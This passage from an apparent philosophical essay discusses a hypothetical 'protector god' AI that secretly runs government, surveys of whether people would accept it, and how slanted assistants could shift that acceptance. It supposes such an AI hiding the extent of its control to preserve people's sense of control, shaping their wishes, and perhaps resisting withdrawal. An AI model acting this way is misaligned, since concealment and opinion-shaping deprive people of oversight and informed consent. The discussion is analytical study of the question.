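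The texts did not change how much control anyone had over the government. If the risks are real, people who read about them came away with a more accurate sense of their control, but a false warning might have had the same effect. No text described the risks of human officials, who can be just as secretive and hard to challenge, so some of the change may come from reading criticism of any government. A version that criticised human officials in the same terms would show how much of the change was specific to AI.

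These results help explain the protector god's secrecy. If even a favourable account of AI makes people feel less in control of routine administration, an AI that wanted to preserve their feeling of control would have good reason not to tell them it was running much more than that.

### Answering for a life one hasn't lived

According to Weijers, Smith doubts that surveys about the experience machine can work at all, arguing that respondents can't fully adopt the state of mind of someone who really faces the decision. Weijers disagrees, and the objection does seem too strong as a general rule. A painter can know that she doesn't want her husband to secretly pay people to buy her paintings, even though the sales would delight her if she never found out. She can say what she values without predicting how she would feel.

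She is less able to say how she would react if she discovered the arrangement after twenty years, when the sales had paid for her house and the encouragement had made her a better painter. She might be furious or grateful. Similarly, people who reject a protector god today could be right about what they value now but wrong about whether they would want to end the arrangement after living with it.

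People's values might also change before anyone built such a system. Suppose 45% of people say this year that they would accept a hidden AI, and 55% say so in ten years. They might have learned from a decade of using AI that it was trustworthy. But Jakesch and colleagues tested a slanted assistant that shifted opinions by about as much in a single writing task, so everyday assistants that slightly favoured hidden AI might explain the whole increase.

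The survey would give the same totals in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to know what the assistants had said about the idea, and whether people who used different assistants, or none, had changed their minds as much.

People who grew up under a protector god AI might want to keep it because they were used to it, but De Brigard's results suggest that people who grew up without one might reject it for the same reason. The AI could also have shaped the first group's wishes. People could reduce that problem by agreeing to a hidden AI for only ten years. It would then reveal what it had done and withdraw for a year before they voted again, though they would need some way to make it withdraw.
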